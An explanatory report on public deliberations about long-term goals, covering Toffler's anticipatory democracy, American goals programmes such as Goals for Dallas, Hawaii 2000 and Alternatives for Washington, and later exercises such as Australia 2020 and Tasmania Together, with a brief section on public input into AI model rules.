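# Past public deliberations on desired futures and on the values of AI

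## What is a public deliberation about desired futures, and how can its success be judged?

A public deliberation about desired futures is an organised exercise in which ordinary people discuss what they want a city, a country or a technology to become, and pass their answer to someone with the power to act on it. It is deliberation because participants receive information, hear other people's reasons and may change their minds before they decide. Governments, cities and civic groups have run such exercises since the 1960s, mostly to set long-term goals for a place. Since 2023, AI companies and public bodies have asked similar questions about how AI should behave and what people should use it for.

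Organisers choose who may join, how long the exercise lasts and what the participants do, and these choices strongly affect the result.

### One question, four formats

Suppose a regional government wants to know what the region should be like in 30 years. It could commission an opinion poll, in which a polling firm asks a random sample of perhaps 1,500 residents the same short questions. The OECD's *Guidelines for Citizen Participation Processes* (2022) explains that random selection makes the answers statistically representative of what a population thinks at a given moment. The government learns that, say, 60% of residents put affordable housing among their three main hopes for the region and 45% put clean rivers there. But the polling firm wrote the list of hopes, nobody told the respondents what affordable housing or clean rivers would cost, and some of them had never thought about the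 question before the call. In a 1991 book quoted by Democracy Journal, the political scientist James Fishkin proposed a variant, the deliberative poll, to estimate what the public would think if it had a better chance to weigh the matter.

In an open consultation, by contrast, the government puts the question on a website, holds some town hall meetings and lets anyone reply. It might receive 4,000 comments, including ideas that no polling firm would have listed (reopen the old railway, move the university) and a long submission from the builders' federation. But it cannot tell from the comments how many residents share any of these views. The OECD cites research showing that people who answer open calls are disproportionately older, male, well educated, affluent, white and urban. Written comment periods also favour established organisations, which have the time and staff to prepare a submission.

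In a visioning exercise, participants imagine several futures before they say which one they want. Clement Bezold's *Anticipatory Democracy and Aspirational Futures* (2010) describes how his organisation, the US-based Institute for Alternative Futures, runs these exercises. Participants look at trends and forecasts, typically 10 to 50 years ahead, and turn them into scenarios: the future they expect, one in which things go wrong, and one or two in which they achieve something ambitious. They then agree on a shared vision, set goals that follow from it and test strategies for reaching them. Our region would get a few contrasting scenarios and a vision statement such as "a place where young people can afford to stay". The method does not specify who takes part or who writes the scenarios. *Democratising the future*, an article from the British innovation foundation Nesta, criticises experts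 for often presenting finished futures to the public and leaving people little room to challenge them or add their own.

The fourth option is a citizens' assembly. The *Assembling an Assembly Guide* by DemocracyNext, a research institute that promotes the format, defines it as a group that organisers select by lottery (sortition) to be broadly representative of a community, and that spends significant time learning and deliberating to reach collective recommendations. In the version the OECD recommends, the authority sends between 2,000 and 30,000 invitations to a random sample of the population, then draws the members from those who accept so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, gender, location and social position. After several weekends, 100 residents might recommend that the region stop building on farmland, allow taller buildings in its towns and raise a local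 tax to pay for trams, and report how many members voted for each part. The process is slow and expensive, and almost no one in the region takes part. Even so, the OECD had counted 733 deliberative processes with lottery-selected members by October 2023, including smaller citizens' juries and panels.

The formats overlap in practice. An authority can collect ideas through an open call and hand them to an assembly, and an assembly can spend half its time on visioning.

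### Toffler and anticipatory democracy

The case for putting such questions to the public regularly owes most to the American writer Alvin Toffler. *Future Shock*, his 1970 book, takes its title from his term for the disorientation people suffer when too much changes too fast, and its last chapter turns from individuals to governments. Toffler argued there that rapid change made institutions' goals obsolete while also multiplying them, so that plans for roads, schools and hospitals cancelled or reinforced one another by accident. Three American presidents had noticed the problem and given it to experts. Eisenhower appointed a commission in 1960 that included a general, a judge, some industrialists and a labour leader, but Toffler judged that its paperback, *Goals for Americans*, had no effect on the public or on policy. Johnson introduced a budgeting system that tied programmes to goals but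 left open who chose the goals. Nixon set up a small technical staff in the White House. Toffler thought all three presidents took for granted that goals are set at the top.

His objection was mostly practical. Planners need feedback from the people their plans affect, and in a tightly connected society even a small group can stop everything by a strike or sabotage. Goals that leaders set without the people concerned therefore become increasingly hard to carry out. Elected legislatures did not supply the missing feedback, because politicians looked no further than the next election and legislatures lacked the time and resources to think about the distant future. Pollsters asked voters about particular issues, never about the general shape of the future they preferred.

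Toffler's remedy was to ask people directly what kind of world they wanted "ten, twenty, or thirty years from now". He proposed "social future assemblies" in every nation, city and neighbourhood, whose members would serve for short periods, as jurors do. Technical staff would work out the social and economic costs of each goal, so that an assembly could produce a coherent list of priorities that others could compare with their own. The assemblies would only advise elected representatives, and their results would be temporary. Seats might represent places and social groups such as labour, churches, women, students and ethnic minorities; he did not propose a lottery. He conceded that no technique could guarantee equal representation for all.

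Toffler's scheme was bold but had little evidence behind it. He had no working assembly to describe, so he relied on simulation games, including one in spring 1969 in which 50,000 high school students in three American cities followed teams on television through an imaginary war in the Congo and phoned in their advice. Other people were thinking along similar lines. Action Foresight's *Anticipatory Democracy (AD)* also points to the future workshops of Robert Jungk and to the work of Johan Galtung, Fred Polak and Elise Boulding.

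Experiments soon followed, among them the statewide programmes Hawaii 2000 and Alternatives for Washington, and Toffler asked Bezold to edit a book about them, *Anticipatory democracy* (Bezold, 1978). In the introduction, Toffler defined anticipatory democracy as "a process for combining citizen participation with future consciousness". According to *Anticipatory Democracy Revisited* (Bezold, 2006), he also put the complaint about legislatures more sharply there, arguing that representative government was the key political technology of the industrial era and was now overloaded by the number of decisions it faced. One contributor, David Baker, reviewed 15 American experiments and drew practical advice from them. He recommended that organisers secure about $100,000 a year (some $360,000 in 2005 dollars), settle the main topics early, build ties with the bureaucracy, involve policy makers from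 the start and present findings throughout.

The overload argument has a weak point. If legislators already face more decisions than they can handle, an assembly that sends them 60 more proposals adds to the load. An assembly helps only if its answer makes some later decisions easier, which depends on what the organisers asked for.

### Ends, priorities and means

Organisers of a public deliberation can ask people about ends, priorities or means. Ends are the things that matter, such as clean rivers, decent work and children being able to afford to live near their parents. Priorities are how much of one end people would give up for another, for example how much farmland they would lose to bring rents down. Means are the measures that serve the ends, such as a tram line, a tax or a change to the planning code.

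These are worth distinguishing because they call for different knowledge. Residents know best what they value, but they may be wrong about a factual matter such as whether a tram line would reduce traffic, and more discussion will not help without evidence. Setting priorities takes both kinds of knowledge. The public should decide how to weigh two goods, but people cannot do this sensibly without some idea of what they would have to give up for each. Toffler had roughly this division of labour in mind when he gave his assemblies technical staff.

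Answers about ends also tend to be easy to agree with and of limited use. The Citizens' Assembly of Scotland, which met over eight weekends between October 2019 and December 2020, considered "What kind of country are we seeking to build?" Its opening vision statement, reproduced in the Scottish Government's formal response, called for a Scotland that leads with "integrity, honesty, humility and transparency". Few people would oppose that, so it would not help a minister choose between two budgets. The assembly also made 60 recommendations, many of them about means. According to the Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland* research report, 58 of the 60 won the support of more than 75% of members. This shows broad agreement but is little help in deciding which proposal to fund first.

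AI raises all three kinds of question. A company that trains a chatbot has to decide whether it should serve what users want at that moment, their longer-term good, or the safety of people outside the conversation. These ends conflict when someone asks for detailed information about a dangerous drug, and then the company needs an order of priority. It also has to set rules so specific that they look technical, such as the default reply when a user asks whether abortion is wrong. The chatbot could take a side, set out the main positions or decline to answer. These are means, but choosing among them requires deciding how much neutrality matters compared with frankness, so even a rule this specific raises a question about ends.

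Developers already put such choices into model rules, the written principles they use to train or judge a model, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Members of the public can help write these rules, as about 1,000 Americans did in 2023 in Collective Constitutional AI, an Anthropic experiment. But Toffler's division of labour is harder to apply here. An engineer can estimate the price of a tram line with some confidence, but it is much harder to predict how one sentence in a model's rules will affect millions of conversations.

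### Four tests of success

Organisers seldom plan an evaluation from the beginning, Bezold noted in 2006, and nobody had systematically compared the long-term effects of most futures commissions. Participants' enthusiasm is a poor substitute, since people often enjoy exercises that change nothing. Four questions cover most of what an evaluator would want to know:

- Who took part, and how closely did they resemble the people who will live with the result?
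- Were their views informed and considered, or first reactions?
- Could the output guide a choice, by ruling something out or putting one thing ahead of another?
- What uptake followed, meaning any traceable use of the result by those with power to act, from a formal reply to a changed law, budget or model rule?

The Scottish assembly is a good case for testing them because government researchers and academics from Edinburgh and Newcastle observed it from the inside. It did well on who took part. Recruiters picked households at random in each of Scotland's eight parliamentary regions, interviewed people face to face and filled quotas for age, gender, ethnic group, education, disability, geography and political attitudes. The assembly had 104 members.

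The results on informed and considered views were mixed. The Scottish Government researchers found that members learned a good deal and ended up knowing more than the general population, and that their discussions were consistently respectful. But there was little scrutiny or challenge in the small groups, partly because the organisers emphasised cohesion and consensus so heavily. The expert speakers also offered a limited range of perspectives.

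The assembly did worst at guiding a choice, which the researchers attributed to the breadth of its question. Organisers could not prepare evidence in advance because they did not know which topics would come up, and the recommendations were so broad that officials might struggle to turn them into policy. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, contrasted the assembly with its Irish model, which took up abortion and other specific issues and led to changes in the law. Ireland and Scotland differ in many other ways, so these two cases cannot show that the breadth of the question was responsible, but the explanation is plausible.

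The Scottish Parliament debated the report in February 2021, a month after publication, and in November the government replied with the actions it was taking or planning on the individual recommendations. These responses count as uptake, but they are weaker evidence of the report's influence than a new law would be, because a government can list things it meant to do anyway.

A deliberation that scores well on one test may not score well on another, because different parts of its design produce each result. Choosing members by lottery affects who takes part but not the quality of the evidence they see. Fishkin's *Deliberative Democracy* makes a related distinction between political equality, meaning the equal consideration of everyone's views, and deliberation. Some features help on one test and hurt on another. A broad question lets members raise whatever they care about but leaves them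 too little time to examine any of it. Uptake depends mainly on the people who receive the result. In 2018 São Paulo's city council invited users of its online services portal to say what was wrong with it. The roughly 320 people who took part were not representative of the city, but the council built a new portal with their help and, according to the OECD, cut the rate at which users gave up by 30%. The council had a narrow problem, wanted it solved and could act alone. The OECD advises an authority to involve citizens only if it has room to act on their advice and its senior leaders intend to consider it.

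One of three recurring failures in these exercises is capture, in which a group with a stake in the result controls the agenda, evidence, membership or summary. Even the suspicion of capture can do harm. Ministers announced the Scottish assembly together with a bill for an independence referendum, and one opposition member of parliament told the researchers they expected "a Government stitch up".

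Low salience means that the public, the press and politicians pay little attention to an issue or an exercise. In March 2021, two months after the Scottish assembly reported, about half of the people in a Scottish Government survey could not say what it was for, and 78% had had no contact with it. About 4% felt they knew a lot about it, compared with 25% for the Scottish Parliament. Politicians run little risk in ignoring a body that few voters know much about.

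Non-implementation is the failure of those in power to carry out what the participants recommended. It is measured by the implementation rate, which is the share of recommendations carried out. This rate can vary a lot depending on how one counts recommendations that were only partly carried out and policies that were already under way.

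## What did American goals programmes of the 1960s and 1970s achieve?

From the mid-1960s to the late 1970s, dozens of American cities and states ran goals programmes, in which residents joined task forces, attended meetings or filled in questionnaires about what their community should become. The earliest predated Toffler's *Future Shock* and drew partly on the kind of exercise he criticised. Lowery (1978), in *An Examination of Gateways*, a dissertation on the goals programme in Greensboro, North Carolina, calls Eisenhower's 1960 commission on national goals the forerunner of these local groups. The commission invited the public to discuss its goals only after writing them, while most local programmes tried to involve people earlier. The local programmes attracted large numbers of people, and several left buildings, institutions or policies behind, but hardly anyone checked how much of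 this would have happened without them.

### Goals for Dallas

J. Erik Jonsson, chairman of the electronics company Texas Instruments, became mayor of Dallas early in 1964, two months after President Kennedy was assassinated there. Dallas then had a reputation as the "city of hate". *Dream big*, Barta's admiring look back written 50 years later, describes the Dallas of that time as insular, often intolerant and virtually run by business interests. Jonsson wanted the city to write down what it hoped to become, and he and 26 community leaders set up Goals for Dallas. The city council endorsed the programme but did not start it, according to the Dallas Municipal Archives' *Goals for Dallas Publications and Memoranda, 1969-1985*. The programme's planning method reportedly came from Texas Instruments. Jonsson stepped down as mayor in 1971 but chaired the programme until 1976, according to the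 DeGolyer Library, which holds his papers.

The work began in December 1965. A planning committee chose 13 local writers, who each reported on one aspect of the city with help from national experts. The committee then picked people to draft the goals. The Dallas Historical Society's *Goals for Dallas Records* describes them as men and women of diverse races, creeds and occupations, there "to represent all Dallas citizens". They met for four days in June 1966 at Salado, a small Texas town. The American Assembly, the Columbia University body that had run Eisenhower's commission, was one of the meeting's two sponsors, according to the library record of the proceedings, *Goals for Dallas* (1966).

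Dallas also held much larger neighbourhood meetings. *Some Interactive Media and Citizen Participation Projects* (1974), a listing in the Oregon magazine *Rain*, reported an attendance of 100,000 and 106 resulting goals in 12 areas, with definite steps and deadlines for reaching them. That attendance would be nearly one in eight of the city's roughly 840,000 inhabitants, unless the organisers counted some people several times. Because the Salado group had already produced a first set of goals, most attendees were probably commenting on a draft.

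By October 1974, some eight years after Salado, the organisers considered about 27% of the goals achieved, which would be 29 of the 106. The figure is easier to believe because it is modest for a self-assessment, but it's less clear what they were counting. In 2014 the Dallas Observer's *50 Years Ago, the Mayor Formulated Dozens of "Goals for Dallas"* reviewed the 1967 version and found few measurable goals. One clear goal was kindergarten for every five-year-old, which the city largely achieved. The article also counted "museums of excellent quality" as achieved, though that is a matter of judgement. It considered the goal of linking the State Fair grounds to downtown by parkland or broad boulevards basically hopeless.

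The Municipal Archives credit the programme with a bigger library system, a community college district, a new city hall, a revamped medical school and the University of Texas at Dallas. But Jonsson was involved in some of these in other roles. He had helped found the research centre from which the state created the university in 1969, and as mayor he could have proposed a new city hall without a goals programme. The programme may still have mattered, because a project on a list that thousands of residents have discussed is easier to defend than a mayor's own scheme. If so, it worked mainly by building support for plans the city's leaders already had, which is useful but is not the same as the public choosing its own goals.

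The Dallas goals did not address race, although the city was segregated and the programme reportedly had 100,000 participants. Eisenhower's commission, a small group of national appointees that held no public meetings, had called racial discrimination morally wrong in 1960 and wanted to end it in higher education by 1970. The most likely reason for the omission in Dallas is that business leaders chose the essayists and the drafters, though the surviving descriptions do not show whether anyone raised race and lost the argument. The Dallas Observer's *Don't Waltz Around Desegregation on Goals for Dallas*, a hostile column about a later mayor's plan to revive the programme, points to Jonsson's poor relations with the city's Black community.

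Local opinion of the Goals for Dallas programme remains divided. D Magazine's *Goals for Dallas* calls it the city's "blueprint for the next two decades", while the Dallas Observer's columnist thought it had produced little. The Observer's *Goals for Dallas* recounts that the organisers adopted another 205 goals in 1976–77 and that the programme lingered into the early 1980s.

### Hawaii 2000

In late 1967 the Hawaii Economic Association invited George Chaplin, a newspaper editor, to give the talk that led to Hawaii 2000. He took his topic from an article about a project on the year 2000 at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The project's chairman, the sociologist Daniel Bell, wanted to work out the future consequences of current policies in time to design alternatives. Chaplin thought Hawaii would be a good place to try this because it was a small, isolated and ethnically mixed new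 state. According to *Back To The Future* (Burlingame, 1999), a retrospective in the Honolulu Star-Bulletin, his talk led to discussions with the governor and the leaders of both houses of the legislature, which provided some money.

On 30 June 1969 Governor John Burns of Hawaii signed an executive order creating the Governor's Conference on the Year 2000. Over the next year ten task forces studied aspects of the state's future, smaller conferences met, and high-school students ran workshops. The main conference took place in August 1970. In 1971 the state set up a "permanent" Commission on the Year 2000. Three years later, according to Rain, it was working on population growth, alternative economic futures and the teaching of futures studies.

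Institutions are the easiest result to trace. *Anticipating Alternative Futures* (Lowry and Kim, 2003) lists a futures research centre at the University of Hawaii, the state commission and a futures component in the planning unit of the state's courts. But Lowry and Kim, who taught planning at the university, judged that the effect of futures studies on ordinary public planning had "not been dramatic". State and county plans rarely looked more than ten years ahead. Planners and legislators argued that nobody can know the future and that current problems took up all their time. This is close to Toffler's 1970 complaint about government. In one later project, students at the university worked out several possible futures for 12,000 acres of sugar plantation that were about to fall out of use. The city's planning director had commissioned the work but did not formally follow it up, although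 local community groups asked for extra copies.

James Dator, a political scientist who joined the university in 1969 and helped coach the project, gave the best-known verdict on it. In 1999 he told Burlingame that the sessions were "still the best any community has ever done" but that one could also see them as a failure. The oil crisis of 1973 had restructured the world economy and ended innovation in local government, and in his opinion Hawaii never recovered.

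Dator was judging his own project, so his praise needs some discounting, and the oil crisis explains only part of the failure. He also recalled that the participants had correctly foreseen the rise of information technology and had wanted Hawaii to become a hub for it. The state never took the necessary steps, and he called that effort "an utter failure". The forecast was right here and the goal was clear, so what was missing was somebody with the job of acting on it. On the environment the participants were wrong. They had expected people to care a great deal about pollution and ecology, and by 1999 Dator thought the public cared almost entirely about the economy. (A visioning exercise can easily mistake the worries of its own year for a lasting trend.)

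Burlingame writes that ideas from the conference influenced legislation for years, but he names no laws. He describes the participants only as scholars, legislators, planners, students and "every stripe of citizen", so it is hard to say how closely they resembled the population.

### Alternatives for Washington

Governor Dan Evans of Washington state announced his programme to the Seattle Rotary Club on 2 January 1974, according to the broadcaster TVW. It was more elaborate than either of its predecessors. Slaton (1990), who had helped to run similar experiments in Hawaii, describes the steps in the dissertation *Televote*.

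The organisers first chose a task force of 150 people from 4,000 nominees, aiming to match the state's population by race, profession, place and social position. A further 2,500 people answered three rounds of a Delphi questionnaire about which trends inside and outside the state would affect it most. In a Delphi questionnaire, participants see the group's answers after each round and can change their own. Ten area conferences followed in the summer, each with 150 to 200 residents. This material was developed into 11 alternative futures for the state, and newspapers printed a long questionnaire describing them. More than 26,000 readers sent back their preferences. Because these readers had selected themselves, the organisers also put the questions to a random sample of 6,000 people by telephone and post, and two thirds of them replied. Television programmes explained the process and took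 calls from viewers.

The vote produced a set of preferred policies. Evans then asked the public to consider the harder question of budget priorities, and a second round of meetings and polls dealt with costs and trade-offs. Few other exercises of the period went on from choosing goals to setting priorities.

It's unclear whether this second stage worked. A historical note in Archives West's *Cooperative Extension Service Alternatives for Washington Project Records, 1974-1975* calls the results "somewhat general and inconclusive". People wanted growth, a clean environment and a government that was cheaper and easier to understand. If the legislature learned only this from the programme, it learned very little. But the note may be unfair to the second stage, since the records it accompanies all come from the first.

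In October 1974 the organisers expected a quarter of a million people to take part that year. Later accounts put the total at a little over 60,000. The components for which Slaton gives numbers add up to about 34,000 people, most of whom only returned a newspaper questionnaire. The papers had distributed more than a million copies, so fewer than 3% came back. Slaton also quotes an estimate that a third of the state's 3.5 million residents had some contact with the programme, but this probably includes many who merely received the paper. She responds to such low figures by asking when 60,000 people in any state had last answered a call to help set its agenda, particularly when their legislators were ignoring the programme. That is a fair point about public interest, but it doesn't show how much thought people put into their answers.

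The closest to an independent evaluation is *Teledemocracy* (1987), in which the political scientist F. Christopher Arterton studied 13 projects that used communications technology to involve citizens. Slaton reports that Arterton thought the Washington organisers had often picked people who were already politically active. The task force was balanced by sex, age, race and region, but its members' average income was well above the state's median. Arterton reached a similar conclusion about the other government-linked projects Slaton discusses, none of which included many poor or less educated people. Alaska's transport department held televised town meetings in 1980 and recruited two of its three groups of participants at random. Even so, 80% of participants in Anchorage and 87% in Juneau had attended college.

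Slaton accuses Arterton of applying impossible standards, since he faults open programmes for being unrepresentative and random samples for leaving people out. She is right that no single design could satisfy him, but the income gap is a finding about who took part, and it holds whichever standard one prefers. Arterton also reported benefits. He found that many participants went on to further involvement in planning and activism and kept up contacts with officials after the programme ended, and that a Seattle transport authority started its own call-in television programme.

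### Did Washington carry out 80% of the recommendations?

Bezold reports that five years after Alternatives for Washington ended, his institute asked the state budget office how many of the programme's recommendations were in place, and the answer was about 80%. Legislators had taken little part in the programme, and the next governor, Dixy Lee Ray, was hostile to it. Bezold credits the programme with improving public understanding enough to get the proposals passed anyway.

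Bezold does not say how the office counted, how many recommendations there were, which ones failed or how partial measures were treated. According to Archives West, the programme's sponsor was the state's Office of Policy Planning and Fiscal Management. As its name suggests, this office handled money as well as planning, so Bezold's institute was probably asking the sponsor, or its successor, to assess its own programme. Bezold and his institute also promoted such programmes.

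The larger difficulty is working out what the state would have done anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of 100 recommendations were in place five years later, but 30 of these were already in the governor's plans when the programme began, and neighbouring Oregon adopted another 25 in the same years with no such programme. That would leave at most 25 to credit to the public's efforts. Nobody seems to have collected the real numbers. Arterton credited the programme with making people more aware of controlled growth, and several conservation measures passed after participants had discussed them. But states all over the country were passing environmental laws in the 1970s, so these measures may have passed anyway.

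Some of the facts that make the 80% sound impressive also count against Bezold's reading of it. If most of the recommendations went through without help from the legislature's leaders and against the governor's wishes, the public may have become a powerful force behind them. A simpler explanation is that the recommendations were broad and popular, and that politicians would have moved in that direction on their own. For example, almost any government would meet a recommendation to protect the environment while encouraging growth.

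The claim still has some support. Arterton, who had no stake in the programme, also found that many of its recommendations later became part of state policy. What participants asked for and what the state did therefore probably overlapped, but we can't tell from the 80% figure how much of that overlap the programme caused.

### Other states and cities

Programmes elsewhere varied widely in form, and Rain describes several as they stood in October 1974. Goals for Georgia, which Governor Jimmy Carter had requested in 1971, held a televised discussion with viewer calls and then a statewide conference on each of eight policy areas. In Iowa 2000, local and regional meetings elected delegates to a governor's conference. Every television station in Iowa also broadcast a 23-question quiz about the state's future in January 1974. New Hampshire Tomorrow helped to form 58 "Action Teams" on matters such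 as pollution and land purchase, but it had closed by the time Rain's listing appeared.

In Austin, Texas, the planning director, Dick Lillie, wanted to hear from individual residents rather than the chamber of commerce or the home builders. Barton Creek Time Stream's *Goals Program Assembly Maps Citizen Participation* recounts that the 1973 goals assembly gave priority to protecting sensitive areas such as Barton Creek, in line with the aims of new environmental groups. Participants later complained that the city's master plan took too little account of their concerns.

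Greensboro's programme, Gateways, held a citizens' day, set up task forces on the resulting goals and planned a second citizens' day for 1977. Lowery credits the programme with 12 major accomplishments and concludes that residents will get involved before a crisis forces them to, but he recommends changes so that more of the goals are carried out.

### Televote

Most of these programmes relied on volunteers or on people the organisers had picked. Televote was meant to get considered opinions from a random sample. Vincent Campbell had tested the first version on school issues in San Jose, California, in 1973–74, but with self-selected participants. About 5,500 people registered, but only about 15% voted on any given issue, and ethnic minorities were greatly underrepresented. Campbell judged that the votes had some effect on four of the seven issues already on the school district's agenda.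 Votes on issues raised by students, parents or his own staff had no tangible effect.

In 1978 Ted Becker, Richard Chadwick and Slaton redesigned the Televote method for Hawaii's constitutional convention. They dialled random telephone numbers and asked people to take part, and 50–65% of those eligible usually agreed. Each recruit received a brochure with undisputed facts, several options, and arguments of almost equal length for and against. Recruits were to read it, talk to family and friends, and then phone in their answers. Only 10–15% did so unprompted, so staff rang the others, sometimes repeatedly. For each of the first two Televotes, the team signed up about 550 people and got about 400 responses.

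The repeated calls were essential because white men with high incomes and a good education were heavily overrepresented among the first 150 people to answer the first Televote. The final sample was much closer to the population, but white residents still made up 35% of the first Televote and 38% of the second, compared with about 26% of potential voters. Slaton also acknowledges that participants were slightly better educated than average.

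The two subjects were citizen lawmaking and the selection of judges. A newspaper had already polled the public on both in January and April.

| Answer | January poll | April poll | Televote |
|---|---|---|---|
| For citizens' initiatives | 39% | 53% | 86% |
| Against | 7% | 18.5% | 14% |
| Unsure or no reply | 54% | 28.5% | not offered |
| Voters should elect judges | 37% | 29% | 17% |
| Governor should appoint judges, with Senate approval | 30% | 20% | 16% |
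| Commission should choose judges, and voters later confirm them | not offered | 36% | 50% |

The January poll and the headline Televote result both covered initiatives and referendums together. The jump to 86% is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers forgot to include an "undecided" box and six months of public debate had passed since January. In the Televote, 74% of participants thought it should not be too easy to get an initiative on the ballot. The same share wanted signatures from every island, although about 80% of participants lived on Oahu, the most populous one. On judges, support moved away from both simple options towards a compromise. This is roughly what one would hope to see if people had read the brochure, but the researchers had no control group at this stage, so they could not separate the brochure's effect from that of the public debate.

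The convention rejected initiatives and referendums, and gave voters no say over judges. Half of the delegates answered a survey afterwards, and 85% of these respondents rated Televote very or somewhat useful. They had used its results in bargaining and floor debates, often to support opinions they already held. The university's vice president, who had funded the work, then told Becker of "heat from downtown" and withdrew the money for assistants, printing and postage.

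Later in 1978 the team asked registered voters which of 59 issues the legislature should take up. The most popular, with 78%, was competency tests in reading and writing for high schools. The researchers had not expected this result, and politicians had seldom mentioned the issue. This is a good argument for letting participants help set the agenda.

### Why the movement faded

Toffler had formed an Anticipatory Democracy Network to connect people working on such projects. *1976* (2009), a report on futurists in Washington, DC, says the network "died on the vine" within about a year of a large convention there. One participant thought futurists don't like to organise. Sally Cornish of the World Future Society, a membership body for futurists, blamed the usual lack of follow-through after conventions. Meanwhile, newspapers and congressional committees kept consulting famous forecasters such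 as Herman Kahn, whose work did not require public meetings.

Separate state programmes also faded, which personalities cannot explain. Most depended on one governor or mayor, and Bezold observes that successors often ignore efforts they did not start. Alternatives for Washington ended early in 1977, just as Evans left office. Funding was another weakness, as the Hawaii researchers discovered when their results annoyed state officials. The oil crisis probably made it harder to interest governments in the year 2000 when they had urgent economic problems, though of the sources cited here only Dator gives it such a central role.

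Legislators also had little reason to continue the programmes. A goals exercise added to their workload and created a rival claim to speak for the public. By contrast, they had reasons to keep the Alaska legislature's teleconference network, which began in 1977. It let residents of remote towns testify at committee hearings on current bills, and legislators could use it for their own research. Some disliked the extra scrutiny, and the state's House of Representatives briefly suspended coverage of hearings. But most legislators came to use the network and feared the public's reaction if they closed it. Annual attendance rose from 8,745 in 1981 to 17,661 in 1984, according to Arterton.

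## What happened when later governments asked citizens to set long-term goals?

The American goals programmes of the 1970s mostly depended on one governor or mayor, and little protected their results once that person left. Later governments that ran similar exercises tried to protect the results better. The Australian government answered every idea in writing. The Australian state of Tasmania created a board by law to track its goals, and Wales put goals into an Act that binds public bodies. The main institutions of the European Union signed a joint promise to follow up. Only the Welsh goals still have legal force, and even there the official reviews are disappointing.

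| | Australia 2020 | Tasmania Together | The Wales We Want | Conference on the Future of Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Prime minister's initiative | Premier's initiative, then a 2001 Act | Pilot for a planned law | Joint declaration by three EU institutions |
| Recruitment | Invited delegates, open submissions | Appointed group, then open consultation | Open participation | Lottery for panels, open online platform |
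| Numbers | Over 1,000 delegates, 8,800 submissions | 22 in the first group, over 5,000 responses in 2010 | 6,474 people in the first year | 800 panel members, 43,734 online contributions |
| Output | 962 ideas | 24 goals, 212 benchmarks | Comments on draft goals, then a report | 49 proposals, 326 measures |
| Formal reply | 262 pages, nine new ideas taken up | Parliament's votes on revised goals | The Bill itself | Commission communication, June 2022 |
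| Years later | A few projects, no lasting goals | Board closed in 2012 | Act in force, limited effect | No treaty change, but regular citizens' panels |

### Australia 2020

More than 1,000 people met in Canberra on 19 and 20 April 2008 to help shape a vision for Australia in 2020, less than five months after Kevin Rudd became prime minister. The organisers invited the delegates rather than drawing lots, and ministers helped to run the discussions. HealthBulletin's *Australia 2020 Summit* lists Jenny Macklin, the minister for Indigenous affairs, as co-chair of the group on Indigenous Australia. Other people contributed through a youth summit, local summits, more than 500 school summits and 8,800 submissions, according to *Government response to the Australia 2020 Summit* (Rudd, 2009).

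The summit generated 962 ideas. Worthington (2009), who took part in two of the local summits, pointed out in *Australia 2020 Summit Response* that the government took almost a year to reply. But the reply ran to 262 pages and covered every idea. Rudd announced that work would start immediately on nine of them, just under 1%. These included $50 million for research towards a bionic eye, a children's television channel, a scheme for older skilled workers to mentor others ("Golden Gurus") and a team of civilians to respond to emergencies in the region.

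That low percentage is a poor measure of the summit's effect. If the organisers had merged the 962 ideas into 200 before sending them on, the same nine projects would have made an adoption rate of 4.5%. Besides the nine, Rudd claimed credit for several larger measures on which the government had already acted, including a review of the tax system, a white paper on homelessness and a scheme to reduce carbon emissions. The case that the tax review resulted from the summit is fairly good. The government announced the review about three weeks afterwards and said that ideas from the summit had heavily influenced its terms of reference. The case for the carbon scheme is much weaker, because Rudd had promised emissions trading before the 2007 election.

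Rudd had asked for a vision, but most of the nine ideas his government chose were small projects it could start on its own authority, and none was a goal for 2020. Dynamic Business' *Government's lukewarm response to G20 summit ideas* (the headline misnames the summit) reported the disappointment of one delegate, the head of the welfare organisation UnitingCare Australia, who had wanted a national plan to fight poverty. Such a plan would have required the government to put poverty ahead of other spending, while a bionic eye, one of the ideas it chose, did not require it to set priorities in this way.

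The delegates share some of the blame. *2020 vision suffers from near-sightedness* (2009), a post on a blog about freedom of information, described the reaction to the government's reply as somewhere between "underwhelmed" and "disappointed". But it also criticised much of the summit's own chapter on governance as repetitive and incoherent, and some of its ideas as trite. The summit brought together 1,000 people for only two days, which left them little time to do better. Geoff Mulgan, who was involved in the project and later headed Nesta, advises organisers to let people agree on the facts and the problems before anyone proposes solutions.

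Mulgan also remembers the summit as an ambitious project that got schools and newspapers across Australia thinking about water, climate change and ageing. This may have been its main benefit, but it is hard to know. *Our futures* (Ramos, Sweeney and colleagues, 2019), a Nesta guide with a foreword by Mulgan, reports that rigorous evaluations of such exercises were still rare.

The children's channel went on air in December 2009. The Senate rejected the carbon scheme twice that year, and Rudd lost office in June 2010. His government had left the other ideas to existing policy processes or to other groups, so it's unclear who would have noticed if no one acted on them.

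### Tasmania Together

In May 1999 Tasmania's Labor premier, Jim Bacon, appointed 22 residents from different backgrounds to develop a long-term plan for the state. *Tasmania Together* (2012), an entry in the online catalogue of participation projects Participedia, describes the plan as an attempt to calm local disputes over gambling machines in pubs, the clear-cutting of forests and a cut in the number of members of parliament. Bacon modelled it on Oregon Shines, a similar plan in the United States. Another 60 people joined the group for a three-day conference, the draft went to 14,000 residents for comment, and public meetings followed. The final version, published in October 2000, had 24 goals and 212 benchmarks.

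This plan was unusual because its benchmarks let anyone check later whether the state had met its targets. Each benchmark paired an indicator and its current value with targets at five-year intervals. The Tasmanian Department of Premier and Cabinet's *Inquiry into State Plan Reporting* (2008) reproduces a revised version of the plan from 2006. One of its 12 goals was "a reasonable lifestyle and standard of living for all Tasmanians", which is as hard to disagree with as the Scottish assembly's vision. But a benchmark under that goal was specific: low-income couples had spent 72% of their income on food, electricity, housing, transport and health in 2001, and the plan aimed to reduce this to 55% by 2020. Another benchmark in the plan aimed to raise the share of people who felt safe in public places at night from about 41% to 56%.

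The benchmarks had no order of priority, as Participedia's entry also points out. A treasurer who could fund either cheaper housing or safer streets would find a target for each in the plan, but no indication of which the public wanted more. With 212 benchmarks, officials could claim that almost any budget served some of them.

The Parliament of Tasmania's *Tasmania Together Progress Board Act 2001* called the plan "an overarching framework for planning, budgeting and policy priorities". The Act created a board of nine, seven of whom were to be broadly representative of the community. The premier chose them after inviting public nominations and consulting the other parties. The board had to report regularly on progress and review the goals every five years after consulting the public, and both houses of parliament had to approve any change. But the Act did not require any department to meet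 a target or even to explain why it had missed one. The board needed the premier's approval to demand information from a department.

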